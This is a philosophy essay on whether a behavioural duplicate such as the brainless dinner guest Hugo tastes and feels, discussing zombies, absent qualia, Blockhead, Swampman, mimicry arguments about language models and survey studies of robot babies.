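If Hugo is a zombie, it is unclear what he means when he says that his tongue hurts. Lloyd's *Twilight of the Zombies* approaches this question through a story about a philosopher who borrows a scanner that detects felt experience, points it at himself and finds none. He starts holding up a sign with a star on it whenever he uses a mental word, to warn his friends that he means something different by it. Soon he is starring his words for colours and smells too, and perhaps his entire language, which he calls Zombish.

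Lloyd turns this into a dilemma. If we can interpret Zombish consistently, with every starred word standing for whatever plays the corresponding part in a zombie, then zombies are possible, but without the scanner no one can tell which language anyone, including himself, is speaking. A scientific theory of pain would read the same in both languages and gain the same support from the same experiments. If we can't interpret Zombish consistently, then the zombies who would speak it are impossible.

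Lloyd's example of a word that might cause trouble is "discover", which he takes from Larry Hauser. Suppose a zombie announces a new element. If discovering something requires noticing it, and zombies notice nothing, then he has not discovered the element, and neither has anyone else. The same problem would arise at dinner if Hugo were the first to say that the oysters were off. The doubter in Robb's version of the objection can easily avoid this problem. She already says that Hugo sees and tastes in the everyday sense, so she can also say that he noticed the oysters were off, and star only the words for how things feel. This makes her language more likely to be consistent, but it leaves her on the first side of Lloyd's dilemma, where she has to say how she knows that her own words don't need stars.

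McDermott also uses asterisks, but tries to show that there is no difference for them to mark. A zombie's *pain makes it *want the *pain to stop. The *pain comes in degrees, from trivial to *agonising, distracts the zombie from whatever it was doing, seems to be somewhere around the knee, lasts a while and goes away. McDermott imagines a visitor who tells a zombie that it experiences nothing. The zombie asks whether being conscious would make food taste better or Brahms sound more beautiful. The visitor has to say no each time, because everything would seem just as it does now. McDermott concludes that the concept of a zombie, once spelled out, is the concept of a person.

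He compares believers in zombies to people who think banknotes have intrinsic worth beyond the value people attach to them. They might imagine a world where the notes lack this worth but people work, save and gamble for them as before. Nothing would be missing from that world. The example is persuasive because most of us already think the value of money depends on how people treat it. A toothache seems different, since it hurts however anyone responds to it.

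Two states can also match in every description their owners give and still differ. Suppose Ruth and Paul both say they locked their front doors, with equal confidence and equally good reasons, but only Ruth did. Their beliefs match in every way they could mention, yet Paul's door is unlocked. McDermott would point out that anyone can try the handle, whereas nobody can find the difference between *pain and pain. This reply depends on the assumption that a real difference must be one that other people could in principle observe. He openly accepts a requirement of this kind, arguing that he would beg the question if he assumed that zombies had a point of view of their own. But the requirement is close to the verificationism that Tanney says she can do without, so she can't simply adopt his argument.

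### Absent qualia

Shoemaker has an argument that avoids this requirement. It concerns "absent qualia", the supposed case in which a state does everything that pain does but has no felt quality. Pain makes people cry out, and it makes them believe that something is wrong with their bodies and that they feel a certain unpleasant way. A state with the same causal role would produce all of these effects, including the last belief. If such a state could lack any felt quality, Shoemaker asks, what right does Paul have to reject the suggestion that his own states lack it? Looking inward will not help, because he would form the same belief either way, and neither will a brain scan, because he would first have to know that the people whose brains served for comparison had real feelings.

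Shoemaker draws his conclusion in these steps:

1. If absent qualia are possible, the felt quality of pain makes no difference to what pain causes.
2. If a feature of a mental state makes no difference to what the state causes, nobody can know about it.
3. People do know how their pains feel.
4. So absent qualia are impossible.

He denies that this is verificationism, the view that every meaningful statement must be open to checking. He claims that when ordinary people talk about how they feel, they are talking about something they can know. In the second step, he adds that knowing about a thing requires it to have effects. He also allows that two people's colour experiences might differ systematically without any outward sign, so he doesn't hold that behaviour reveals everything about how things look to someone.

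In *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, Block (1980) attacks the first step. He imagines a body like yours with a hollow head. Inside, a little man watches a bank of lights connected to the sense organs. A blackboard shows the number of the current state, and the man uses an enormous table on the wall to look up which buttons to press and which number to write next. The table describes you, so the whole system has your functional organisation. When you have a headache and call for aspirin, the system also calls for aspirin. The little man need not have a headache, and Block sees no reason to suppose that the system has one. He calls its state "ersatz pain". He doesn't present the story as proof that absent qualia are possible, since intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate and the system seems to lack thoughts as much as feelings.

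Block uses the example of a computer that works by moving fluid through pipes to show that the first step doesn't follow even if ersatz pain is possible. An electrical machine could do the same calculations with no fluid, yet the fluid computer would stop if you drained it. Similarly, Paul's pain might make him cry out only because of how it feels, while something else makes the man with the hollow head cry out. Block thinks Shoemaker confuses the claim that Paul's own pain could lose its felt quality and keep the same effects with the weaker claim that some other state could have those effects without the felt quality. The possibility of ersatz pain supports only the weaker claim, which is compatible with Paul knowing how his pain feels.

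This is the best version of the objection to Tanney, because it avoids the drawback that Chalmers accepts. The feeling can explain why Paul swore. The doubter only has to say that something else explains why Hugo swore, as she did when she said that he "registered" the salt. But Block's comparison with computers doesn't settle whether "hurts" is like "calculates", as Tanney thinks, or like "wet", as the doubter thinks. We say that the fluid machine and the electrical one both calculate, but we withhold "wet" from the electrical one because it is dry.

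Shoemaker defended his conclusion in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, and part of his original worry does seem to survive Block's reply. If Paul and the man with the hollow head reach the same belief about their headaches, the felt quality may cause Paul's belief, but Paul has no further test for whether he is the one who has it. Macpherson (2010), in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, takes the worry seriously but still rejects Shoemaker's conclusion, partly because zombies at least appear conceivable and partly because of Anton's syndrome, in which blind people claim that they can see. She thinks introspection differs between someone who has the experience and someone who only believes that he has it, because the first person's evidence includes the experience itself. She says she could know that she was conscious even if everyone else on Earth were a zombie.

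Patients with Anton's syndrome show that someone can be badly wrong about whether he sees, but they don't show that a state could have the whole causal role of seeing without the experience, because they are blind and other people can find this out. Macpherson's claim about knowledge doesn't depend on these patients. If that claim is right, the doubter doesn't need to defend her confidence that her own tongue is sore just because a zombie would sound equally confident.

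### From functional duplicates to Hugo

Even if Shoemaker is right, he has shown only that a functional duplicate of Paul must have feelings. His argument depends on a state that produces the same beliefs as pain, and nobody can tell from the outside whether Hugo has such a state. Hugo complains about his tongue whenever Paul would, but he may do so without any inner belief about how it feels. McDermott makes the same assumption of internal similarity explicitly, since his zombies match people on the inside, at least in how information flows.

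To extend either argument to Hugo, we need the further premise that anything that behaves as Paul would in every ordinary situation also has inner states related to one another as Paul's are. Dennett comes close to asserting this when he says that a zombie that behaves like us must be capable of all our reflections about ourselves, on the grounds that our behaviour depends on such reflections. That is a reason to expect the same of Hugo, but it does not prove that nothing else could produce the behaviour.

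Tanney cannot easily supply the premise herself. By ordinary standards Hugo believes that his tongue hurts, since he says so sincerely and avoids the hot coffee. Shoemaker's argument also requires that a state of pain produced this belief, but a belief in Tanney's sense need not involve any particular inner process. Anyone who wants to use Shoemaker's argument on Hugo's behalf has to know what happens in Hugo between the hot soup and the complaint.

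## Does it matter how the duplicate's behaviour is produced?

The guests know that Hugo has no brain, but nobody knows what he has instead. Tanney's thesis applies to duplicates however different they are from us inside, so it implies that nothing found inside Hugo should make anyone take back "he tasted the salt". Two cases from the 1980s challenge that claim most strongly. In one, a machine selects everything it says from a stored list. In the other, lightning creates a perfect copy of a man, and the copy has no past.

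### Block's machine

Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) argues against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can keep up a sensible conversation. Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible way a typed conversation of fixed length, say an hour, could go. When someone types an opening remark, the machine, which philosophers now call "Blockhead", finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and types the next line. When the person replies, it finds one that begins with those three lines and types the fourth. It never works out what to say. The man with the hollow head in Block's earlier story also depended on a table, but that table described a person's inner states and how each leads to the next. Blockhead has no such states, so it isn't a functional duplicate of anyone.

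To turn Hugo into a Blockhead, engineers would have to list possible dinners from start to finish. Each entry would pair everything his sensors had registered and everything he had done so far with his next remark or movement. For example, the entry for one evening, up to a particular mouthful of soup, would have him put down his spoon and ask for water.

Block thought his machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that all the intelligence it showed belonged to its programmers. He compared it to a two-way radio, which also passes on other people's thinking, except that the machine's programmers did their thinking beforehand. He denied that the same is true of every computer, because programmers could give a machine the ability to reason and learn, and it could then reach conclusions that had never occurred to them. The table machine can't, because its makers have already considered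 everything it will say. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processes that produce it.

Block's argument was about intelligence, and a creature can taste things without being clever. But it also weakens the guests' case for saying that Hugo tastes. Their evidence was that he compared two wines and changed his mind about whether the first was sour. If Hugo is a Blockhead, a programmer worked out years ago that a man like Paul would call that wine sour and then take it back, and Hugo himself compared nothing when he spoke.

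Tanney can treat the table as she treats secret pretence, as a ground that counts against Hugo only because it would count against anyone. Suppose the guests found a loudspeaker in Hugo's chest and a man called Otto in the next room, choosing each remark from the readings of a chemical sensor. They would say that Otto, not Hugo, had changed his mind about the wine, and they would say the same of Paul if they found the loudspeaker in him. This is a better reply than insisting that Hugo tastes the wine anyway because every prediction Ruth makes by assuming so will come true.

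Like the exception for pretence, this doesn't commit her to caring what Hugo is made of. If silicon chips in Hugo's chest work out each remark from what he has just sipped, he does the comparing himself, and the case of Otto gives no reason to deny that.

### Could there be such a table?

In *Beyond computational equivalence*, Palminteri and Wu (2026) reply to Block that science deals with what is physically possible. A machine with infinite memory could not exist, they say, and if it did, it would take forever to find its replies. A scientist still waiting for an answer could reject the machine from its behaviour alone.

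The list is finite, not infinite, because Block limits the length of the conversation. But a finite list can still be too long to build. Suppose that each remark at dinner could take only ten forms and that a dinner contains a hundred remarks. There are then 10<sup>100</sup> possible dinners, while the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A list for a lifetime would be longer still. It could not fit inside Hugo, and if it filled a region larger than the observable universe, retrieving a reply would take billions of years.

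Block could accept all this, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a coherent counterexample is enough for that. McLaughlin and Rose, in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, report that the computer scientist Stuart Shieber takes a position in between. Shieber grants that passing a conversational test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but thinks that the laws of nature prevent Block's machine from passing one. If he is right, the guests needn't worry that Hugo is a Blockhead, even though they understand what one would be.

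Engineers could shorten the table by removing repetition. A vast number of entries would describe dinners at which Hugo has already called the first wine thin. Instead of writing that into each entry, the engineers could store "first wine: thin" in one place and let his later remarks depend on it. Hugo would then have a memory. They could do the same with his liking for the second wine and his dislike of oysters. Each change would replace part of the list with a process that does something Paul also does.

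Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) make a similar point about natural selection in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They say Blockheads could never evolve, because the obvious way to act reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. This gives some support to the premise that Shoemaker's argument needs in order to apply to Hugo, which is that whatever behaves like Paul must have inner states related to one another as Paul's are. The support is limited because, although a real duplicate would need to store what he has tasted and use it later, there may be many ways of doing that, and some may be very unlike Paul's.

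### A man without a past

In a story Donald Davidson published in 1987, he is standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his physical replica, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson says there is one. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never encountered them or anything else, and he doesn't see how it could mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts.

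His reason is that what a speaker means by a word depends partly on how he learned it. When Paul says "salt", he means salt partly because he learned the word at tables where there was salt. Swampman has never encountered salt and makes the right noise only by luck.

Suppose lightning creates a replica of Paul, which walks in to dinner and waves to Ruth. "He waved because he recognised me" is false, because the replica and Ruth have never met. "He remembers my wedding" is also false, because the replica wasn't there. Tanney can accept both results without changing any concept, since people already take back "he remembers it" when they learn that the person wasn't there.

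"He pulled a face because he tasted the salt", by contrast, doesn't depend on the replica's past. It explains the face by what is on the spoon now and what he can detect. So Tanney's test of asking what a word explains is a reasonable way to sort the words that require a history from those that don't. Davidson's list fits this fairly well, since it includes recognition, meaning and thought but not sensation. If Davidson is right about meaning, the replica is in an odd position, because he would taste the salt and then say nothing meaningful about it. But this would not last, since by dessert he has met Ruth, and at the next dinner he can recognise her. It would be strange if soup started to have a taste for him only once he had acquired this history.

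Some philosophers think history matters to minds in general. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan 2014) begins by quoting Davidson's Swampman story. Schwitzgebel and Pober name Millikan, Fred Dretske and Karen Neander as defenders of teleofunctionalism, the theory that a mental state depends on what something in the creature is *for*, which depends on the past. A heart is for pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped earlier animals to survive. The lump in Swampman's chest pumps just as well, but it has no such history and so isn't for anything. The theory implies that Swampman, unlike Davidson, has no mind.

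If that is right, even "tastes" applies only to things with the right kind of history. Yet a doctor could explain Swampman's pulse by the pumping in his chest without knowing whether he had ancestors, and Ruth can explain the replica's grimace in the same way. The teleofunctionalists' appeal to history is more useful when something goes wrong. A diseased heart is still a heart because it is supposed to pump, and its history explains what "supposed to" means. But Paul's replica tastes the soup correctly, so Ruth doesn't need to appeal to history.

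Dennett (1997), in *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, calls it "origin chauvinism" to hold that a thing's origin alone makes it mysteriously different, usually in value. He accepts that origin may matter legally. For example, only wine made under the direction of a certain château's owners may carry its name, but a perfect imitation is just as good to drink. Similarly, an atom-for-atom duplicate of you might have no right to your belongings and not deserve your punishments. Dennett thinks it "preposterous nonsense" to add that the duplicate would not be a feeling, conscious person, and he compares the idea to racist beliefs about blood. He was answering people who think that nothing manufactured could be conscious, but his argument applies equally to Swampman.

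The charge doesn't apply to everything Davidson says. He compared having a thought to having sunburn. Two people's skin may be in exactly the same state, but only the person burned by the sun has sunburn. There is nothing mysterious or chauvinist about that distinction. But when the question is about feelings, the comparison supports Dennett, because a burn from a lamp hurts just as much as one from the sun.

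Dennett's charge doesn't help Blockhead either. If lightning had produced the table by chance, there would be no programmers whose intelligence Blockhead could be using, and still nobody would have compared the wines. The objection to Blockhead is about how it finds its remarks this evening, regardless of where it came from.

Dennett allows that a conscious robot's history might matter in practice. Building a complete adult mind by hand could be so difficult that engineers would do better to make an infant robot and let it learn. A real Hugo might therefore have had something like a childhood. But this is only a claim about the easiest way to build him, and Dennett would consider him no less conscious if someone managed it another way.

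### Consciousness as the best explanation

Many people who agree with Tanney about Hugo would instead argue that it is reasonable to infer that he is conscious because consciousness explains his behaviour better than anything else does. This is an inference to the best explanation, like a doctor's inference from a rash to measles. Gilbert Harman used this kind of case to introduce the idea in 1965. He said that when we infer a fact about someone's experience from his behaviour, we infer that this fact explains the behaviour better than some other explanation would.

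Palminteri and Wu build their "behavioural inference principle" on this passage. According to the principle, we should attribute consciousness to a system if doing so helps to explain and predict its behaviour. They are arguing against researchers who would first check whether the system carries out the same computations as a conscious brain. Nobody could do that, they say, for a system as opaque as a brain or a language model, and scientists only ever had behaviour to go on when they worked out which computations to look for. They express the inference with Bayes's theorem, where C is the hypothesis that a system is conscious and B is its behaviour:

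P(C | B) = P(B | C) × P(C) / P(B)

P(C) is how probable consciousness seemed before we observed the behaviour. P(B | C) is how probable the behaviour would be if the system were conscious, and P(B) is the overall probability of the behaviour, whether or not the system is conscious.

Suppose Ruth first gives a brainless creature a 1 per cent chance of being conscious. She thinks a conscious one would have an even chance of behaving like a dinner guest, and an unconscious one a chance of 1 in 1,000. P(B) is then 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.006. After Hugo behaves like a dinner guest for an evening, her estimate rises to about 83 per cent. Then she learns that a firm built Hugo to act like Paul and adjusted him until nobody could tell them apart. She now thinks he would have behaved this way whether or not he was conscious. His behaviour therefore supports neither hypothesis, and her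 estimate falls back to 1 per cent.

Tanney's version doesn't weaken in this way. A runner who crosses the line first has won, and nothing a doctor learns about his legs makes that less likely. Only something the rules already mention, such as cheating, could disqualify him. But someone who inferred from his win that he has an unusually large heart may have to reconsider when she hears about his new shoes. Tanney thinks calling Hugo a taster is like calling the runner the winner. Hugo has met the standard, and news about the firm doesn't change that unless it reveals something like pretence or a hidden Otto. For Palminteri and Wu, consciousness is more like the large heart, something hidden that they infer because it would account for what they see. They therefore take the causal side in the dispute over what these words explain.

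Their version deals more easily with Blockhead. Once Ruth knows about the table, she can fully explain Hugo's remarks without mentioning tasting, so she no longer has her reason for inferring that he tastes anything. But a neurologist could in principle fully explain Paul's remarks too, by describing his nerves. If that counted as a rival explanation, Ruth would lose her reason for the inference in Paul's case as well. She will naturally say that the neurologist has described how Paul's tasting works, while Hugo has the table instead of tasting. That seems right, but when the engineers show her Hugo's chips, she needs a way to decide which description fits, and Bayes's theorem doesn't provide one.

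Palminteri and Wu also say that P(C) is effectively 1 for other human beings. If it is exactly 1, the theorem gives 1 however anyone behaves, so Ruth can't be inferring from Paul's behaviour that he is a conscious being, though she can infer from it whether he is awake. This fits Wittgenstein's remarks about automata in the street better than it fits a science of hidden causes.

On their principle, then, Hugo's behaviour is not enough. Ruth also needs a prior probability, which they think should be low for things physically very unlike us, and a hypothesis about what sort of computation produces the behaviour. They distinguish their principle on this point from "behavioural equivalence", which attributes consciousness to whatever acts sufficiently like us, however it does so.

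### Aliens and imitators

Schwitzgebel and Pober also rely on inference to the best explanation, and they give a reason for treating some behaviourally sophisticated creatures differently from others. They call a creature "behaviourally sophisticated" if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, in senses that don't assume consciousness. If such creatures have evolved at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once for every billion galaxies, we would be astonishingly lucky to be conscious when nearly all the others were not. It would be like finding ourselves at the exact centre of the universe, and astronomers since Copernicus have learned not to assume that sort of luck. Schwitzgebel and Pober conclude that if an alien steps out of a spaceship and greets us, we should assume it is conscious until we have some reason for doubt.

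One objection is that everyone is special in some respect, just as any five cards make an improbable hand. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that a royal flush calls for an explanation whereas a random hand doesn't, and that consciousness is like the royal flush because so much that people value depends on it. Another objection is that we might belong to a conscious minority of, say, 10 per cent, which would take only a little luck. They reply that nature is unlikely to divide similar creatures arbitrarily, so we should expect some important difference between the conscious and the unconscious ones. If the aliens turned out to be solid wood inside, for example, that would be a reason to doubt that they were conscious.

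The reply is reasonable as long as nobody knows of such a difference. A philosopher who already thinks nerve cells are essential will say she knows of one. Schwitzgebel and Pober would ask her for evidence that an alien could recognise as unbiased. Their follow-up, *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, extends the case against her by arguing that consciousness must be possible in substantially different materials, since behaviourally sophisticated species probably differ a great deal in what they are made of and some of these different kinds are conscious.

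Schwitzgebel and Pober's other argument is about imitation. A viceroy butterfly looks like a monarch, which is poisonous, and birds avoid both. The viceroy has its markings because of how birds react to the resemblance, whether or not it is poisonous itself. A bird that knew this could no longer infer poison from the markings. They see the same arrangement in a toy that says "hello". A person who says the word normally intends to greet someone. The toy makes the sound because its designer expected children to hear it as a greeting, so we can't infer anything from the sound about what the toy intends.

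They think language models are imitators in this sense, though less pure ones. In the main part of training, engineers reward a model only for matching human text. If people had written different things, the model would too, even if the world were the same. Later training complicates this, since engineers also reward correct answers and successful actions. Children also imitate when they learn to talk, but a baby cries because it is hungry, not to imitate hungry people.

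None of this shows that an imitator is unconscious, just as mimicry doesn't show that a viceroy butterfly is harmless. Schwitzgebel and Pober conclude only that we can't infer consciousness from the imitator's behaviour without some further argument. Jonathan Birch (2025), whom Palminteri and Wu cite, describes the same difficulty in AI systems as "gaming" and "mimicry". People look for signs of consciousness in what a system says, but engineers have trained the system on text full of those signs. Palminteri and Wu compare this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

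The guests may therefore infer that Hugo is conscious if he arrived by spaceship, but not if a firm built him to pass for a dinner guest. Schwitzgebel and Pober insist that this is a point about evidence. They take no side on whether a creature's history could affect whether it is conscious, so they take none on whether Swampman is conscious.

But Hugo's behaviour, besides being sophisticated, matches Paul's in detail. He pushes his oysters to the side of the plate exactly as Paul does, which no species that evolved on another planet would do. Such a close match needs its own explanation. Barring an absurd coincidence, somebody probably copied Paul, and if they did so to make an impression on other people, Hugo is an imitator by definition.

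On the other hand, Hugo is a far better imitator than a chatbot. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that an imitator facing a demanding enough audience might have to develop the feature it imitates, and that only something that really has the feature could fool a god-like observer. Hugo's friends are not god-like, but they can observe him for a lifetime. The longer and more varied the test, the weaker the suspicion that he has only the outward behaviour.

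Tanney can accept much of this, since Ruth already discounts what Paul says about wine when he has a cold. But in Hugo's case the guests would have to suspect an imitation even though it included every ability they could test. Schwitzgebel and Pober can make sense of this suspicion because they are asking about phenomenal consciousness, but Tanney would ask what phenomenal consciousness has to do with the word "tastes".

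### Robot babies

McLaughlin and Rose think that behaviour doesn't guarantee consciousness even as a matter of natural law. The opposite view, which they call nomological behaviourism, is that the laws of nature ensure that any two beings with exactly the same dispositions to outward behaviour are exactly alike in phenomenal consciousness. This is weaker than logical behaviourism because it makes no claim about what words mean. They attribute a view of this kind to Dennett, who wrote in 1993 that organisms exactly alike in behaviour must be psychologically alike.

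One counterexample that the laws of nature allow would refute the view. McLaughlin and Rose choose simple creatures because a robot with all the dispositions of a human adult may be impossible. They imagine silicon robots that behave exactly like a newborn baby or a koala. They think engineers could probably make such robots before long, and that the robots would feel nothing, although babies and koalas feel pain.

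This is a weak refutation by itself. A nomological behaviourist will say that the robots *would* feel pain, and McLaughlin and Rose admit that settling this would raise much deeper questions. They instead offer evidence about what other people think. They told participants about a Japanese company whose robot babies looked and behaved so much like real ones that nobody could tell the difference in a full day of caring for them. The company had also made robot koalas, praying mantises and Venus flytraps. In one example, a bee stings both Jane, a two-week-old baby, and Jane-R, her robot double. Participants rated on a six-point scale how far they agreed that each of them felt a sensation of pain, and they answered similar questions about itches, warmth and pressure.

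The 81 people who passed the comprehension checks gave very different answers for the robots and the living things. The effect was large (partial eta squared was 0.76, and researchers usually count 0.14 as large). More of them attributed the feelings to a Venus flytrap than to a robot baby that cried when something stung it. In a second study with 170 people, those who got every question right on a test with tempting wrong answers were generally even less willing to say that the robots felt anything.

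These results are a bigger problem for Tanney than the earlier ones about Jimmy, the simple robot that avoided a box after a shock. Jimmy showed hardly any signs of pain, whereas Jane-R's cry sounds exactly like Jane's. People who knew this still refused to say that she felt pain, and careful thinkers refused more firmly. If public standards alone determine when "feels pain" applies, many competent speakers seem unaware of this.

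There are reasons for caution. A newborn can't compare two pains or retract a report of one, so Jane-R matches a much smaller pattern of behaviour than Hugo does. She also doesn't grow, so within weeks people would be able to tell that she wasn't a real baby. Participants knew from the start that she was a robot, and they always rated the robot just before the living thing, which may have encouraged them to look for a contrast.

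Readers of the story also learn that the company made the babies to train teenagers in infant care and discourage early parenthood, and that a mechanism turns milk into something that looks and smells like the contents of a nappy. They therefore know that Jane-R is a fake in Schwitzgebel and Pober's sense. Participants may have denied that she had feelings because she was silicon, as McLaughlin and Rose suppose, or because her makers had designed her cry to affect teenagers. Researchers could test which explanation is right by describing a silicon baby that had evolved on another planet and cried for its own reasons.

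McLaughlin and Rose's view is also compatible with part of Tanney's thesis. They say that butterflies see yellow things but probably have no visual experiences, and that a robot could likewise see without having any. They would presumably allow the guests to say that Hugo saw the label. They disagree with her about pain and the other feelings.

### One explanation for two kinds of creature

In *Consciousness without biology*, Dung predicts that people would react very differently if they lived with creatures such as "psychological duplicates". These are made of the same materials as today's computers, but they behave exactly as people do and have the same "coarse-grained" functional organisation: they store and process information in the same way at a fairly abstract level, though not nerve cell by nerve cell. With a human face and skin that felt real, such a creature would seem as obviously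 conscious as any friend. Dung says that if we can foresee that better acquaintance would justify us in believing these creatures are conscious, we should move towards believing it now.

Survey participants who had only read about Jane-R can't refute that prediction. But the prediction doesn't establish much on its own, because a good imitator would produce the same conviction, just as the viceroy butterfly's markings convince birds that it is a monarch.

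Dung's main argument is about where a science of consciousness would end up. Researchers start with rough measures that everyone accepts, such as people's reports that they saw something. They look for other abilities that tend to go with these, correct each measure against the others, and ask what underlying process explains why the abilities occur together. In psychological duplicates they would find the same cluster of abilities as in people and the same organisation behind it, but no cortex and none of the brain's rhythms.

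Researchers could then identify consciousness with the organisation that people and duplicates share, or with something biological that only people have. Dung thinks the first option is better by the usual standards for scientific theories. It is simpler and more unified, because one process explains what both kinds of creature do, and it lets researchers predict the whole cluster of reports and abilities wherever they find that process. Those who choose the biological option must either posit two mechanisms for the same abilities, or accept the common mechanism and say that consciousness is something else. If they say that, consciousness no longer explains the reports and abilities that led researchers to look for it.

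Dung also uses a symmetry argument. Duplicates would fail a test for consciousness that requires a cortex, but silicon scientists could design a test that requires chips, which people would fail. He thinks it more sensible to say that neither test applies to the other kind of creature. This is a fair warning about tests, but a defender of biology can answer that she started from the one case of consciousness she is sure of, and that she doubts the silicon scientists' confidence about their own case.

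Ruth used an everyday version of the main argument when she told the cook that both men had left their bowls full because they had tasted too much salt. Dung adds a reason to think that her single explanation would describe something real in both men, but his reason depends on the assumption that duplicates are organised like people. If Hugo were a Blockhead, researchers would find no common process behind the two complaints, and a theory that grouped him with Paul would be unified only in its wording. Dung says in a note that a version of his argument may also be plausible for creatures that merely behave like us, but he doesn't develop it.

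So Dung's argument applies to Hugo only if the guests look inside him and find the right sort of organisation. It would be enough if one part of him stored a record of what the first wine was like and another part used that record to judge the second. Tanney doesn't require the guests to look inside him first, because she doesn't take "they both tasted the salt" to be a report about a mechanism.
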